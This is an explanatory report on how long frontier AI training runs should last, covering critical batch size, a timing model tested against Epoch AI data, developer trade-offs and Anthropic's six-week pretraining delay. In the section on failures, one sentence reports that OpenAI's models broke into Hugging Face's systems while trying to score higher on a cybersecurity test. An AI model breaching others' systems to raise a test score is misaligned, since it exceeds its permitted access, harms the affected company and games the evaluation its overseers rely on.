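Merrill and colleagues (2025) found in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* that the critical batch size also changes during training: it is close to zero at the start of a run, rises quickly and then levels off. They used this finding to train a language model with about a billion parameters, starting with small batches and enlarging them as training went on. The model reached a slightly lower loss than the original version with 43 percent fewer steps. A developer that adds chips during a run could take advantage of the same pattern, because the early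 steps can't make good use of a large cluster.

Each training step also has a minimum duration, because data has to pass through the model's layers one after another and the chips have to exchange results. Dividing the work among more chips doesn't remove these delays.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training*, by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, estimates that a three-month run can reach 10²⁸ FLOP before utilization falls significantly and 10³¹ FLOP before the run becomes infeasible. Shorter runs would reach both limits with less compute. A nine-day run at Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need as many chips as a three-month run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is half the compute at which utilization starts to fall significantly. But the nine-day run would have a smaller model and less data to divide among those chips, so its utilization would probably start to fall with fewer chips.

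Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) gives a similar range for the limit from delays alone, 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP. How quickly this limit falls for shorter runs depends on how developers scale their models. If they increase parameters and data together, while the batch size and the time per step stay constant, the number of steps grows with the square root of compute. A run with a tenth of the time can then use at most a hundredth of the compute, so the limit of 10³¹ FLOP would fall to 10²⁹ FLOP for a nine-day run, still 200 times Grok 4's compute. For runs at today's scale, the falling efficiency of extra chips and the difficulty of getting them will probably matter well before this limit does.

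These limits could also change. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think much larger runs might be possible if developers can increase batch sizes more aggressively or use models with fewer, wider layers, since both would reduce the number of operations that have to happen one after another.

### An illustration with a one-week minimum

Combining the batch-size formula with the reasons for waiting gives a best run length for a developer that rents. The shortest possible run has length m, the minimum number of steps multiplied by the time per step. If the time per step is constant, a run of length L takes L/m times the minimum number of steps. The formula then implies that the run needs 1/(1 − m/L) times the minimum data, so a fraction 1 − m/L of its compute is useful.

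Suppose too that the renter agrees a fixed hourly price when the run starts and keeps the methods known on that date. Starting earlier then multiplies effective compute per dollar by e^(−gL), where g is the sum of the hardware and software rates. The quantity to maximise is

(1 − m/L) × e^(−gL)

The first factor favours longer runs and the second favours shorter ones. Setting the derivative to zero gives L × (L − m) = m/g, so the best length is

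L = (m + √(m² + 4m/g)) / 2

If m is one week and g is 1.5, which corresponds to software improving 3x a year and hardware 1.49x, the best run lasts 45 days. It uses batches less than a fifth of the critical size and needs about 18 percent more data than the minimum. The one-week value is a round number chosen for illustration, not an estimate for any real model.

| Run length | Useful share of compute | Effective compute per dollar (best = 100%) |
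|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 50% | 67% |
| 21 days | 67% | 87% |
| 30 days | 77% | 97% |
| 45 days | 84% | 100% |
| 90 days | 92% | 91% |
| 180 days | 96% | 65% |
| 8 months | 97% | 51% |

Any run of about 23 to 92 days gives at least 90 percent of the maximum. An 8.0-month run, which is best for a developer who buys chips for a single run, gives only about half.

The best length depends more on m, the shortest possible run, than on the pace of progress, at least over plausible values. It is 16 days if m is a day and 102 days if m is a month. With m at one week, the best length is 58 days if software improves 1.57x a year and 35 days if it improves 10x a year. When m is small, the best length grows roughly with its square root. Larger models trained on more data probably have a higher m, so a renter's best run could get longer over time even if chips and software keep improving at the same rates.

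## A test of the model against past training runs

If developers chose run lengths the way the timing model assumes, they would have used recent chips, and those that trained for longer would have had to accept older ones. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* checked these predictions in 2023, and most of them failed. A student wrote it in a mentorship programme that paired Epoch AI's researchers with the Harvard AI Safety Team. After about 50 hours of work, the student was over 95 percent confident that the model doesn't describe how developers chose run lengths in the past, and 85 percent confident that it won't in future. The student still found the limits on run length plausible.

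### Rebuilding the data

The student started with 746 training runs from Epoch AI's datasets and could use only 95, mostly because the others had no recorded length. For these, the student looked up the chip and its release year, then recalculated compute and cost:

compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × 0.3 × running time

cost = number of chips × purchase price per chip

The 0.3 is the utilization, assumed to be 30 percent for every run. Most of the chips were Nvidia's V100 and A100. For the V100, the student used a speed of 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s instead of the 15 × 10¹² in Epoch AI's calculator. The higher figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, so it overstates the chip's speed in any run that used 32-bit arithmetic.

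The cost tests leave out all runs on Google's TPU chips, which had no purchase price because Google only rented them out. This is a serious gap because the excluded runs include PaLM, which used about three times as much compute as any other run published before 2023 in Epoch AI's table of run lengths.

| What the model implies | What the student found |
|---|---|
| No run is longer than the limit | The longest run took 4,320 hours, which breaks only the tightest of four limits |
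| Developers use recent, cost-efficient chips | The average chip was 2.54 years old, with about half the price-performance of the best available |
| Among runs in the same year, longer ones use worse chips | No relationship, except in 2016, which has only four runs |
| Length and compute per dollar are not strongly related | A strong correlation, with R² = 0.85 for runs over 100 hours and 0.862 for runs over 10²⁰ FLOP |

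(R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for.)

### The longest run

The four limits were 42.6 months with hardware progress alone, 9.96 months with hardware and software progress, 9.12 months with hardware progress and rising budgets, and 5.4 months with all three. The two limits that include software progress imply that software improves about 2.5x a year. If it improves 1.7x a year, the rate in the 2022 report, the shortest limit becomes 6.5 months, and a run of 4,320 hours (5.9 months) is within it.

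That run was almost certainly OpenAI Five, the system that learned to play Dota 2. Berner and colleagues put its training time at 180 days, which is exactly 4,320 hours, but restarts and returns to earlier versions stretched the run to 296 days, or 9.7 months, from start to finish. The timing model should use the longer figure because chips and methods keep improving while a run is stopped. At 296 days, OpenAI Five exceeded two of the four limits and came within about a week of a third.

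Other run lengths in the sample may be ambiguous in the same way, since interruptions were common. Sevilla and colleagues noted that Meta's team could not train its OPT model on 128 machines for more than a day or two at a time.

OpenAI Five is only weak evidence against the model, though, because the two limits it exceeded assume that the developer buys all its chips at the start. OpenAI used Google's cloud, varied the number of machines by up to a factor of three, and kept changing its methods during the run. The limit of 10.2 months for developers that can add chips would have allowed a run of this length. Rerun started almost eleven months later and still overtook OpenAI Five, which shows why a very long run can be a poor investment.

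The student also derived two limits directly from the data. One takes the six-month record as a soft limit. The other extends the trend in each year's longest run, which reaches 4,758 hours, or about 6.6 months, in 2030. The average length showed no trend, and the student warned that the records might have risen only because the sample has many more runs from 2019 to 2022 than from earlier years, which makes it more likely to include an unusually long run from that period.

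Both estimates count OpenAI Five as a 180-day run. On that basis, the record had held two years later. Epoch AI's table goes up to July 2025, and the longest run it lists from after the spring of 2023 is Falcon-180B, a language model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, at exactly 180 days. (The table gives 272 days for DreamerV3, a game-playing system from January 2023. But its total compute is about what a single chip would do in that time, so the figure may add up many shorter runs.)

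### Run length and compute per dollar

The strong correlation between run length and compute per dollar looks damaging, but it is the weakest of the results. The number of chips appears in both compute and cost, so it cancels:

compute per dollar = 0.3 × (peak FLOP/s per chip ÷ price per chip) × running time

Only two things on the right-hand side vary, and one of them is run length, so a correlation is almost inevitable. Its strength depends on how widely the two vary. Suppose that length and price-performance are unrelated, as the student found, and that the correlation uses logarithms. Then

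R² = variance of log length / (variance of log length + variance of log price-performance)

An R² of 0.85 means only that price-performance varied about 0.4 times as much as length, which is unremarkable when the lengths span several orders of magnitude. The student also wrote that the correlation was not really surprising.

The result also depends on the cost rule. Epoch AI's original cost estimates charged each run for the share of a two-year period in which it used the chips. Cost is then proportional to length, so length cancels too and the correlation disappears. The student replaced these estimates because the timing model charges the full purchase price to a single run. This is a fair test of the model under its own assumptions, but the resulting correlation reflects the cost rule more than anything developers did.

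A strong correlation is compatible with the model's formula because compute per dollar is nearly proportional to run length when runs are much shorter than the optimum. For example, at the 2022 hardware rate, a 60-day run gets 95 percent more compute per dollar than a 30-day run that ends on the same day.

The run lengths alone contradict the idea that developers chose lengths near the optimum. In Epoch AI's table, runs from before the study range from under two hours to 296 days. With a limit of 9.96 months, even a 30-day run gets about 24 percent of the maximum effective compute per dollar. Developers maximising this quantity would not have trained for such different lengths of time. They may still have been spending sensibly, since a short run wastes little if the chips have other uses afterwards.

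### Old chips and the missing trade-off

At the 2022 growth rate, compute per dollar grows by a factor of 2.04 in 2.54 years, which fits the student's estimate of a twofold penalty. Even a developer that always bought the latest design would have used designs six to twelve months old on average, because new ones come out every one or two years. That leaves at least a year and a half of the 2.54 years unexplained.

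Part of it may come from how Epoch AI dates models. Sevilla told Filan (2024) in *37*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, that Epoch AI uses the public release date because outsiders often don't know when training started. If the student used these dates, the chips would look older than they were when training began. OpenAI Five started in June 2018 but appears in the table under December 2019, so a chip that was new at the start would look almost a year and a half old.

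Developers also can't buy thousands of a chip as soon as it is released. Sevilla told Filan that demand for the H100 quickly outran supply, and that the main shortage was of equipment for packaging processors together with their memory. Such delays and the dating problem probably explain only part of the gap, and the student's finding that many developers used old chips seems sound.

If every developer uses chips that are 2.54 years old, price-performance is always about half of the best available, but it grows just as fast, so the optimal length of a run doesn't change. The model does require that developers that start later get better chips. In the sample, later runs did tend to have better price-performance, although the relationship was noisy.

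The absence of a trade-off between run length and chip quality is also weak evidence against the model, because the model predicts a very small one for runs this short. If a 10-day run and a 100-day run end on the same day, the shorter one can use chips that are 90 days newer. At the 2022 rate, those chips are 7 percent better per dollar. Even a 180-day run would get only about 13 percent less compute per dollar than a one-day run. A few dozen runs would be unlikely to reveal such a difference when price-performance varied so much for other reasons. Chips also improve in steps, and most runs ended before a new chip came out.

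So the test can't show that the formula is wrong. But it supports the student's practical point that better hardware gave these developers almost no reason to delay.

None of the tests covers software, which is a larger omission because software makes up 77 percent of the growth rate behind the 9.96-month limit. The study has no measure of how good each run's methods were. A developer content to use three-year-old chips might still have postponed a run for months to finish testing a better method.

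### What researchers said

The student also emailed many AI researchers to ask how they decide how long to train. Many didn't reply, and many of those who did couldn't discuss it. The most informative answers came from people on the Discord server of EleutherAI, a group that trains open language models. They said they and other researchers generally don't plan around future hardware and software because progress is too hard to predict, especially with large jumps between generations of chips.

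They also claimed that OpenAI had lengthened GPT-4's training by changing hardware partway through. They said that switching to new methods during training could also lengthen it. Their examples were reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, and Constitutional AI, which uses a written set of principles.

This is the study's only direct evidence about how people make the decision, and it fits the wide spread of run lengths. But it consists of informal answers from one community, and the claim about GPT-4 is second-hand. The two methods the respondents named normally come after pretraining, so adopting them would add a stage at the end without changing the main run.

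### The leading runs

Even if nobody plans run lengths, competition could still favour runs near the optimum, as Sevilla and colleagues argued. Their argument concerns only the model with the most compute in each quarter, whereas most of the 95 runs were ordinary ones. The student tried to allow for this by repeating the tests on runs over 100 hours and on runs over 10²⁰ FLOP, and got much the same results. The average chip was 2.53 years old in the longer runs and 3 years old in the larger ones. But these cut-offs were low, since 100 hours is just over four days and GPT-3, published in 2020, used about 3,000 times as much compute as the second cut-off.

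Epoch AI's 2025 update has a better sample for this purpose, with 38 language models that were among the five largest when they came out. It measures the growth in their training time, but not the age of their chips or their compute per dollar. Nobody seems to have repeated those tests on the leading runs of 2024 to 2026.

In the interview with Filan, Sevilla illustrated the selection argument with an analogy to human genome sequencing. Sevilla recalled that one project ran for many years and then lost to another that started later with better technology. But the two projects announced their drafts together in June 2000, after the older one had adopted faster machines, so the example supports upgrading a project as much as starting late.

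Epoch AI's table allows a rough check of the selection argument. In each quarter from 2020 to 2024, the run whose length was closest to 8.6 months was the longest one. That run also used the most compute in 5 of the 19 quarters with more than one entry. Chance alone would produce four or five such matches.

The table is a hard test of the model because it mixes runs with very different budgets, and the model works best when budgets are similar. But runs that used similar amounts of compute don't fit the model well either. In the third quarter of 2023, Amazon's Titan used 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 48 days, while Falcon-180B used 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 180 days. In the last quarter of 2021, the three largest runs took 32, 38 and 57 days, and the shortest used the most compute.

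The very largest runs have much more similar lengths. Six models in the table used more than 10²⁵ FLOP:

| Model | Release | Run length (days) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 95 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 100 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 104 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 92 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 89 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
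| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 90 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |

Compute varies 32-fold across the runs, but their length varies by only 17 percent. The longest run used the least compute, so the differences in compute come almost entirely from the number and speed of the developers' chips.

Some of the similarity may come from guesswork. Google didn't publish the details of Gemini Ultra's training, so Epoch AI estimated its compute partly by guessing how many chips Google had used and for how long, as Sevilla explained to Filan. Sevilla said the estimate could be off by a factor of five.

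If the similarity is real, selection for compute per dollar doesn't explain it well. With a limit of 8.6 months, a 95-day run gets about 69 percent of the maximum compute per dollar, so a competitor with the same budget could have gained a lot by training for longer. A three-month run makes sense for a developer that can reuse its chips or resell them at a small loss, but many other explanations also fit, including impatience to release the model.

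### Whether the limit can survive

Sevilla's understanding, given in a later comment on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, is that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late. This differs from the decision in the timing model, but Sevilla still expected a limit of about a year to be "roughly binding", at least while hardware and algorithms keep improving as fast as in recent years.

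These two views are compatible, because impatience only shortens runs. Short runs can show that developers aren't maximising compute per dollar without showing that they would ever train for longer than the optimum. But because impatience could also explain short runs, they do little to support the limit. The six largest runs in the table are as consistent with a limit of four months as with one of four years. The student similarly noted that many plausible models would have passed the test on the longest run.

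Evidence against the limit would have to show that a developer got more for its money by training for longer than it would have by starting later with better chips or methods. OpenAI Five is the closest case, but Rerun's success suggests that starting later would have been better once the methods were known.

The evidence about behaviour weakens one reason to believe in the limit, because developers that never think about waiting won't avoid an overlong run on purpose. Competition wouldn't prevent a fourteen-month run either, because such a run loses so little efficiency. The limit would then depend mainly on developers' wish to release their models sooner.

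"Roughly binding" is also a stronger claim than "never exceeded". It means runs will lengthen until they approach a year, when better chips and methods will make it unattractive to extend them further. The historical data can't confirm this, because no leading run in the table lasted even four months. If developers always prefer to release their models after five months of training, the limit will be correct but won't affect what they do.

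The student doubted that a better theory of hardware and software progress could determine how long a training run should last. Even with perfect forecasts of both, a developer would know only the lowest cost of finishing a given model in each possible length of time. Its choice of length would still depend on how much it was willing to pay to finish sooner.

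## How developers trade speed, cost and capability

A developer that trains for less than the optimal time gives up some compute but gets its model sooner. The timing model can estimate how much compute is lost, but it doesn't account for the benefit of having the model earlier.

### The price of a short run

When the optimal training run lasts 8.6 months, a three-month run gets 67 percent as much effective compute per dollar. If the effective compute of leading models grows 15-fold a year (5x from training compute and 3x from software), the field makes up that one-third shortfall in ln(1/0.67)/ln 15 of a year, so the shorter run leaves a developer 54 days behind where it could have been.

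This is only an illustration, and it depends on the 15-fold rate, much of which comes from rising budgets. A developer with a fixed budget could catch up only through better chips and methods, and would need about three and a half months.

The calculation also assumes that the end date is fixed and the developer can choose when to start. A developer that already has its chips and methods ready has to choose when to stop instead. Its compute grows in proportion to L, the length of the run, while competing models improve by a factor of e^(G × L), where G = ln 15 = 2.71. Its standing against them at release is proportional to

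L × e^(−G × L)

which is highest at L = 1/G, or 4.4 months.

| Run length | Fixed end date: share of best effective compute per dollar | Loss, in months of progress at 15x a year | Fixed start date: standing against rivals (best = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 28% | 5.6 | 49% |
| 2 months | 50% | 3.1 | 78% |
| 3 months | 67% | 1.8 | 94% |
| 4.4 months | 83% | 0.8 | 100% |
| 6 months | 94% | 0.3 | 95% |
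| 8.6 months | 100% | 0 | 76% |
| 12 months | 94% | 0.3 | 49% |

The six largest runs in Epoch AI's historical table lasted 89 to 104 days, which gives 93 to 97 percent of the maximum in the last column. A race between developers therefore explains these runs better than compute per dollar does. But the race doesn't explain why they cluster so closely around three months, since any length from 2.7 to 6.8 months gives at least 90 percent of the maximum.

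OpenAI faced this choice with GPT-5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI could have waited another year in the hope of releasing a much larger model, but was under intense market pressure to release something better. It released GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, and relied on improvements in reasoning.

A model also loses its advantage quickly. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less. If a new model's lead over these open models lasts only a year, releasing it five months late uses up a large part of that lead.

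But training time is only one part of the wait for a new model. Anthropic held back its finished Mythos model from February to June 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. So at least one developer does not always put early release ahead of everything else.

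### Failures and mistakes in real runs

Shorter runs might also be safer, because there is less time for something to go wrong. The figures available for GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 are detailed enough to check this. Those for GPT-4 come from leaked data analysed by SemiAnalysis, and the rest come from the developers' own reports, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

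| Model | Release | Chips | Pretraining time | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 25,000 A100s | 90–100 days | Not published |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | Up to about 16,000 H100s | 89 days | 466 in one 54-day period |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 2,048 H800s | About 54 days | No returns to an earlier state |
| Beam | 2026 | 6,144 GB300s | 21.9 days | 103 recoveries |

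Of the 466 interruptions to the Llama run, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Meta traced 78 percent of these to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Useful training still took up more than 90 percent of the time, because software handled nearly all the restarts automatically.

Shortening a training run by adding chips makes hardware failures more expensive. Meta had one unexpected interruption for roughly every 50,000 chip-hours. With twice as many chips for half the time, it would probably have had about the same number of failures, but each would have stopped twice as many chips. Suppose failures take up 10 percent of the time on 16,000 chips. On 32,000 chips they would take up about 20 percent, if each stoppage lasts as long as before. The 89-day run would then last about 50 days, rather than the 45 that perfect scaling would give.

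A short run protects against mistakes in the plan. A developer that has chosen a poor design or mix of data may not find out how poor until the model is finished, which happens sooner with a three-month run than a nine-month one. According to Transformer, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that developers need to be sure their algorithms are right before they commit to a large run. GPT-4.5 is an example of what can go wrong with a large, expensive model. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, and saw that as a disaster.

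A developer that finishes a model every three months can also use what it learned from each one in the next. In three years it gets twelve chances to make corrections, while a developer with 8.6-month runs gets four. This advantage is hard to quantify, because developers also learn from small experiments and can change some things during a run. But the timing model leaves it out, because it assumes that methods improve at the same rate whatever the developer does.

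Events outside training are also more likely to interrupt longer runs. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). If such events happen at a constant rate and the risk to each run is small, an 8.6-month run is almost three times as likely to be interrupted as a three-month run.

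The table also shows that run length is a poor guide to efficiency. DeepSeek-V3 was the best open pretrained model of its time, and Epoch AI estimates that it used a tenth of the training compute of Llama 3, the next best. DeepSeek trained for about three-fifths as long as Meta, on an eighth as many chips. It gained far more from better methods than any developer could gain by adjusting run length, since even a three-month run loses only a third of its potential. Part of that gain came from starting later, but DeepSeek also developed some of the methods itself, so another company that waited five months wouldn't necessarily have had them.

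### The final run is a small part of the spending

The timing model maximises the compute of one training run, but a company developing new models spends only a small part of its computing budget on that run. Before the run begins, the company tests ideas at different scales, generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) looked for the same pattern at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and disclosed what they spent.

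Denain and Wu matched each company's spending over a year with the models it released in the year beginning one quarter later, because companies pay for the computing some months before a release. They then converted each model's training compute into dollars:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They didn't know the utilization or the price, so they drew both at random from plausible ranges 50,000 times to get a range of costs.

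| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final runs | Extra share needed to offset a three-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 5% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | 6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | 11% |

The last column applies the timing model to these figures. A run that gets 67 percent of the best compute per dollar needs 49 percent more money to reach the same effective compute. For OpenAI in 2024, the extra would have been about $240 million, or 5 percent of its research compute. A company could reasonably pay that to train for three months instead of 8.6, especially if it can use the chips for experiments afterwards.

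MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is 12.2 percent, which is a lower bound because Denain and Wu removed the cost of training these models but not the cost of the research behind them. These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

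Denain and Wu expected companies that trail the leaders to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to show whether it is right.

A leading developer gets many of its better methods from its own experiments, which take a large share of its compute and use the same chips as the final training run. Delaying that run leaves more chips for experiments in the meantime.

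According to You's estimates, OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them for about three months. Tying up so much capacity would have been "pretty irresponsible", You told Transformer, because OpenAI also had customers to serve and experiments to run.

OpenAI could have spread the same work over 8.6 months, which would have needed about 70,000 chips, or 14 percent of what it had. If a developer's stock of chips is fixed, a longer run leaves more of them free to answer customers' queries, which can't wait until training is over. The basic model doesn't include this reason to prefer longer runs. However, the trained model would have arrived more than five months later. A developer whose stock is growing quickly can instead wait until a three-month run takes up a smaller share of it. Epoch AI found that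 the world's total computing power from Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. If a company's stock grew at that rate, a run that would take up 40 percent of it today would take up 20 percent ten months later.

### When a run begins and ends

DeepSeek-V3 and Beam show how much post-training has grown. Training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, of which only 5,000, or 0.2 percent, went to post-training. Beam's reinforcement learning took more than twice as much chip time as its pretraining. The gap in FLOP is probably smaller, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently.

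Counting that stage extends Beam's run from about three weeks to about seven, which is still far below 8.6 months. For a series of models built on the same pretraining, whether a run exceeds the limit can depend on what is counted as part of it.

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, on the base model it had pretrained for V3. It then trained the same base further and released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Pretraining took less than two months, but DeepSeek was still training models built on that base a year later. If all this counts as one run, it lasted longer than the supposed limit of about a year.

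The same problem arises with Grok 4, a leading model that is widely thought to use the same pretraining as Grok 3, with much more reinforcement learning. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, five months after Grok 3 and at least seven months after Grok 3's 90-day run began, although the chips weren't necessarily working on the model all that time. Based on Epoch AI's compute estimates for the two models, about 30 percent of Grok 4's compute would have come after Grok 3.

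A long run of this kind doesn't refute the timing model, because the developer can change chips and methods along the way. It can apply new post-training methods to an old base model, and it earns money from each release. The limit therefore applies most clearly to pretraining, where the developer has to settle the model's design at the start and has nothing to sell until training ends.

Reusing a base model also makes frequent releases possible. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. The seven-week gap is shorter than any of the six largest pretraining runs in Epoch AI's table, so Anthropic must have overlapped the models' training, reused a base model or pretrained much faster.

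Developers may not be able to keep improving one base model indefinitely. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and others indicated in early 2025 that they could sustain the growth in reinforcement learning compute for only one or two more years before reaching the limits of their infrastructure. Reinforcement learning initially used very little compute, so developers could multiply that amount many times without building new data centres. Once it takes as much compute as pretraining, they can no longer do this, and a new base model becomes relatively more attractive.

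### Models that are cheap to use

Compute per dollar also leaves out the cost of running a model after training. A larger model costs more each time someone uses it, so the model that is cheapest to train may not have the lowest total cost.

Using a model takes about two operations per token for each parameter, compared with six in training. If a model has N parameters, trains on D tokens and later processes U tokens for its users, its lifetime compute is

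6 × N × D + 2 × N × U

The "Chinchilla" rule of roughly 20 tokens of training data per parameter is meant to produce the best model for a given amount of training compute. It doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model after training, so a developer that expects heavy use should train a smaller model on more data.

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters trains on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a model half the size can match it by training on 5 trillion tokens. Training the smaller model takes 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 25 percent more, but it uses half as much compute for each token it processes for users. Once it has processed 3 trillion tokens for users, the compute saved equals the extra compute used in training. A service that handles 100 billion tokens a day would process that many in a month.

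A smaller model needs more training compute to reach the same capability, so it is the worse choice under the timing model. But it is cheaper to run, so it soon becomes the better choice when judged by cost over its lifetime. Reinforcement learning strengthens the case for a smaller model, because the model has to generate many attempts during training, and these also cost less with a smaller model.

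Beam trained on about 1,000 tokens per active parameter, 50 times the Chinchilla ratio. The comparison is rough because Beam uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, while the Chinchilla ratio comes from models that use all of them. The move towards smaller models had begun by 2024, when Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* described a year in which leading developers released surprisingly strong small models but no large ones that were dramatically better than their predecessors.

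This preference tends to lengthen runs. On the same chips, the smaller model in the example takes 25 percent longer to train, and the critical batch size may prevent extra chips from making up the difference. A developer that trains for longer than its rivals may therefore just be spending more on training so that the model costs less to use.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic, a leading developer, announced that it had deliberately delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the industry needed to slow down, and listed the delay among the steps Anthropic had taken on its own. According to the passage, which StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the main reasons were to better protect the model's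 weights (its parameters) and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sees its effect very differently. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in the group's model, the median resulting delay to dangerous capabilities is only two to three days, about 6 percent of the six weeks. The group thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

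The forecasters mainly argue that Anthropic didn't stop its research. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in a note to the essay that smaller-scale work continued and would make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. If Anthropic divides its compute roughly as OpenAI did in 2024, most of its research computing would have continued as usual. Anthropic could also have used the chips meant for the postponed run for experiments in the meantime, instead of leaving them idle.

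The group's estimates for another of Amodei's measures help explain the result. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 14-day wait can have a larger effect than the six-week pretraining delay, which happens only once, because the wait applies to every new model and so repeatedly slows the process by which AI speeds up AI research.

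Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a repeated 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by only 37 days. They explain that researchers keep working during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

The timing model also implies that a six-week delay sets a developer back by less than six weeks, but for a different reason. Suppose Anthropic keeps the length and budget of its run unchanged and ends it six weeks later. At the growth rates behind the 8.6-month limit, its chips and methods will together be about 17 percent better per dollar in January. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that improvement equals about 22 days of progress, so the delay sets Anthropic back by about 20 days instead of 42.

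If Anthropic had kept the original end date, the effective compute lost would have depended on the planned length of the run. Cutting six weeks from an 8.6-month run loses only 1 percent, because effective compute changes little near the optimal length. The same cut to a three-month run loses 37 percent, or about two months of progress. Leading runs are usually closer to three months, so Anthropic would do better to release the model late than to cut its training short.

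The flat optimum therefore can't explain the forecasters' two or three days. Even the 20-day estimate measures how far one model falls behind, whereas Lifland's figure measures when AI reaches dangerous capabilities. That date depends on the whole research effort, and a single pretraining run may not be the bottleneck. This distinction also helps reconcile Lifland with Amodei. Six weeks can matter a great deal to a company competing for customers with rivals a few months away, even if it barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. In October, Anthropic warned investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

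Nobody outside Anthropic can check how much the company lost by the delay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. A commenter on LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time on post-training, as it might have done anyway. If so, it would have lost little. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

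## What a limit on run length does to forecasts of training compute

Training compute for leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, and run length about 1.4x a year. The remaining 3.6x (5/1.4) must have come from more chips, faster chips and better utilization. If runs stop getting longer, compute will grow only about 3.6x a year unless developers add computing power faster than before.

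Compute increases tenfold in 17 months at 5x a year and in 22 months at 3.6x a year. After three years, the slower rate gives 36 percent as much compute as the faster one.

### How much longer runs have contributed

Epoch AI estimated the 1.4x by fitting an exponential trend to the training times of 38 leading models. The 90 percent interval is 1.3x to 1.5x, so training compute would grow 3.8x to 3.3x a year once runs stop lengthening.

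Epoch AI also says that longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in compute. That share comes from a separate breakdown of growth since 2018, not from the 1.4x, which is only about a fifth of 5x growth on a logarithmic scale. In the breakdown, the number of chips grew 1.69x a year, training time 1.53x and the speed of each chip 1.41x. These multiply to 3.6x, less than the 4.2x measured directly, because developers publish different details for different models.

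In this breakdown, more chips and faster chips alone give growth of 2.4x a year. That is probably too low for a forecast of growth with run length fixed, since the breakdown doesn't account for all of the growth and utilization also seems to have risen by about 1.1x a year. But it shows that growth could slow by more than the 3.6x figure implies.

### When runs would reach the limit

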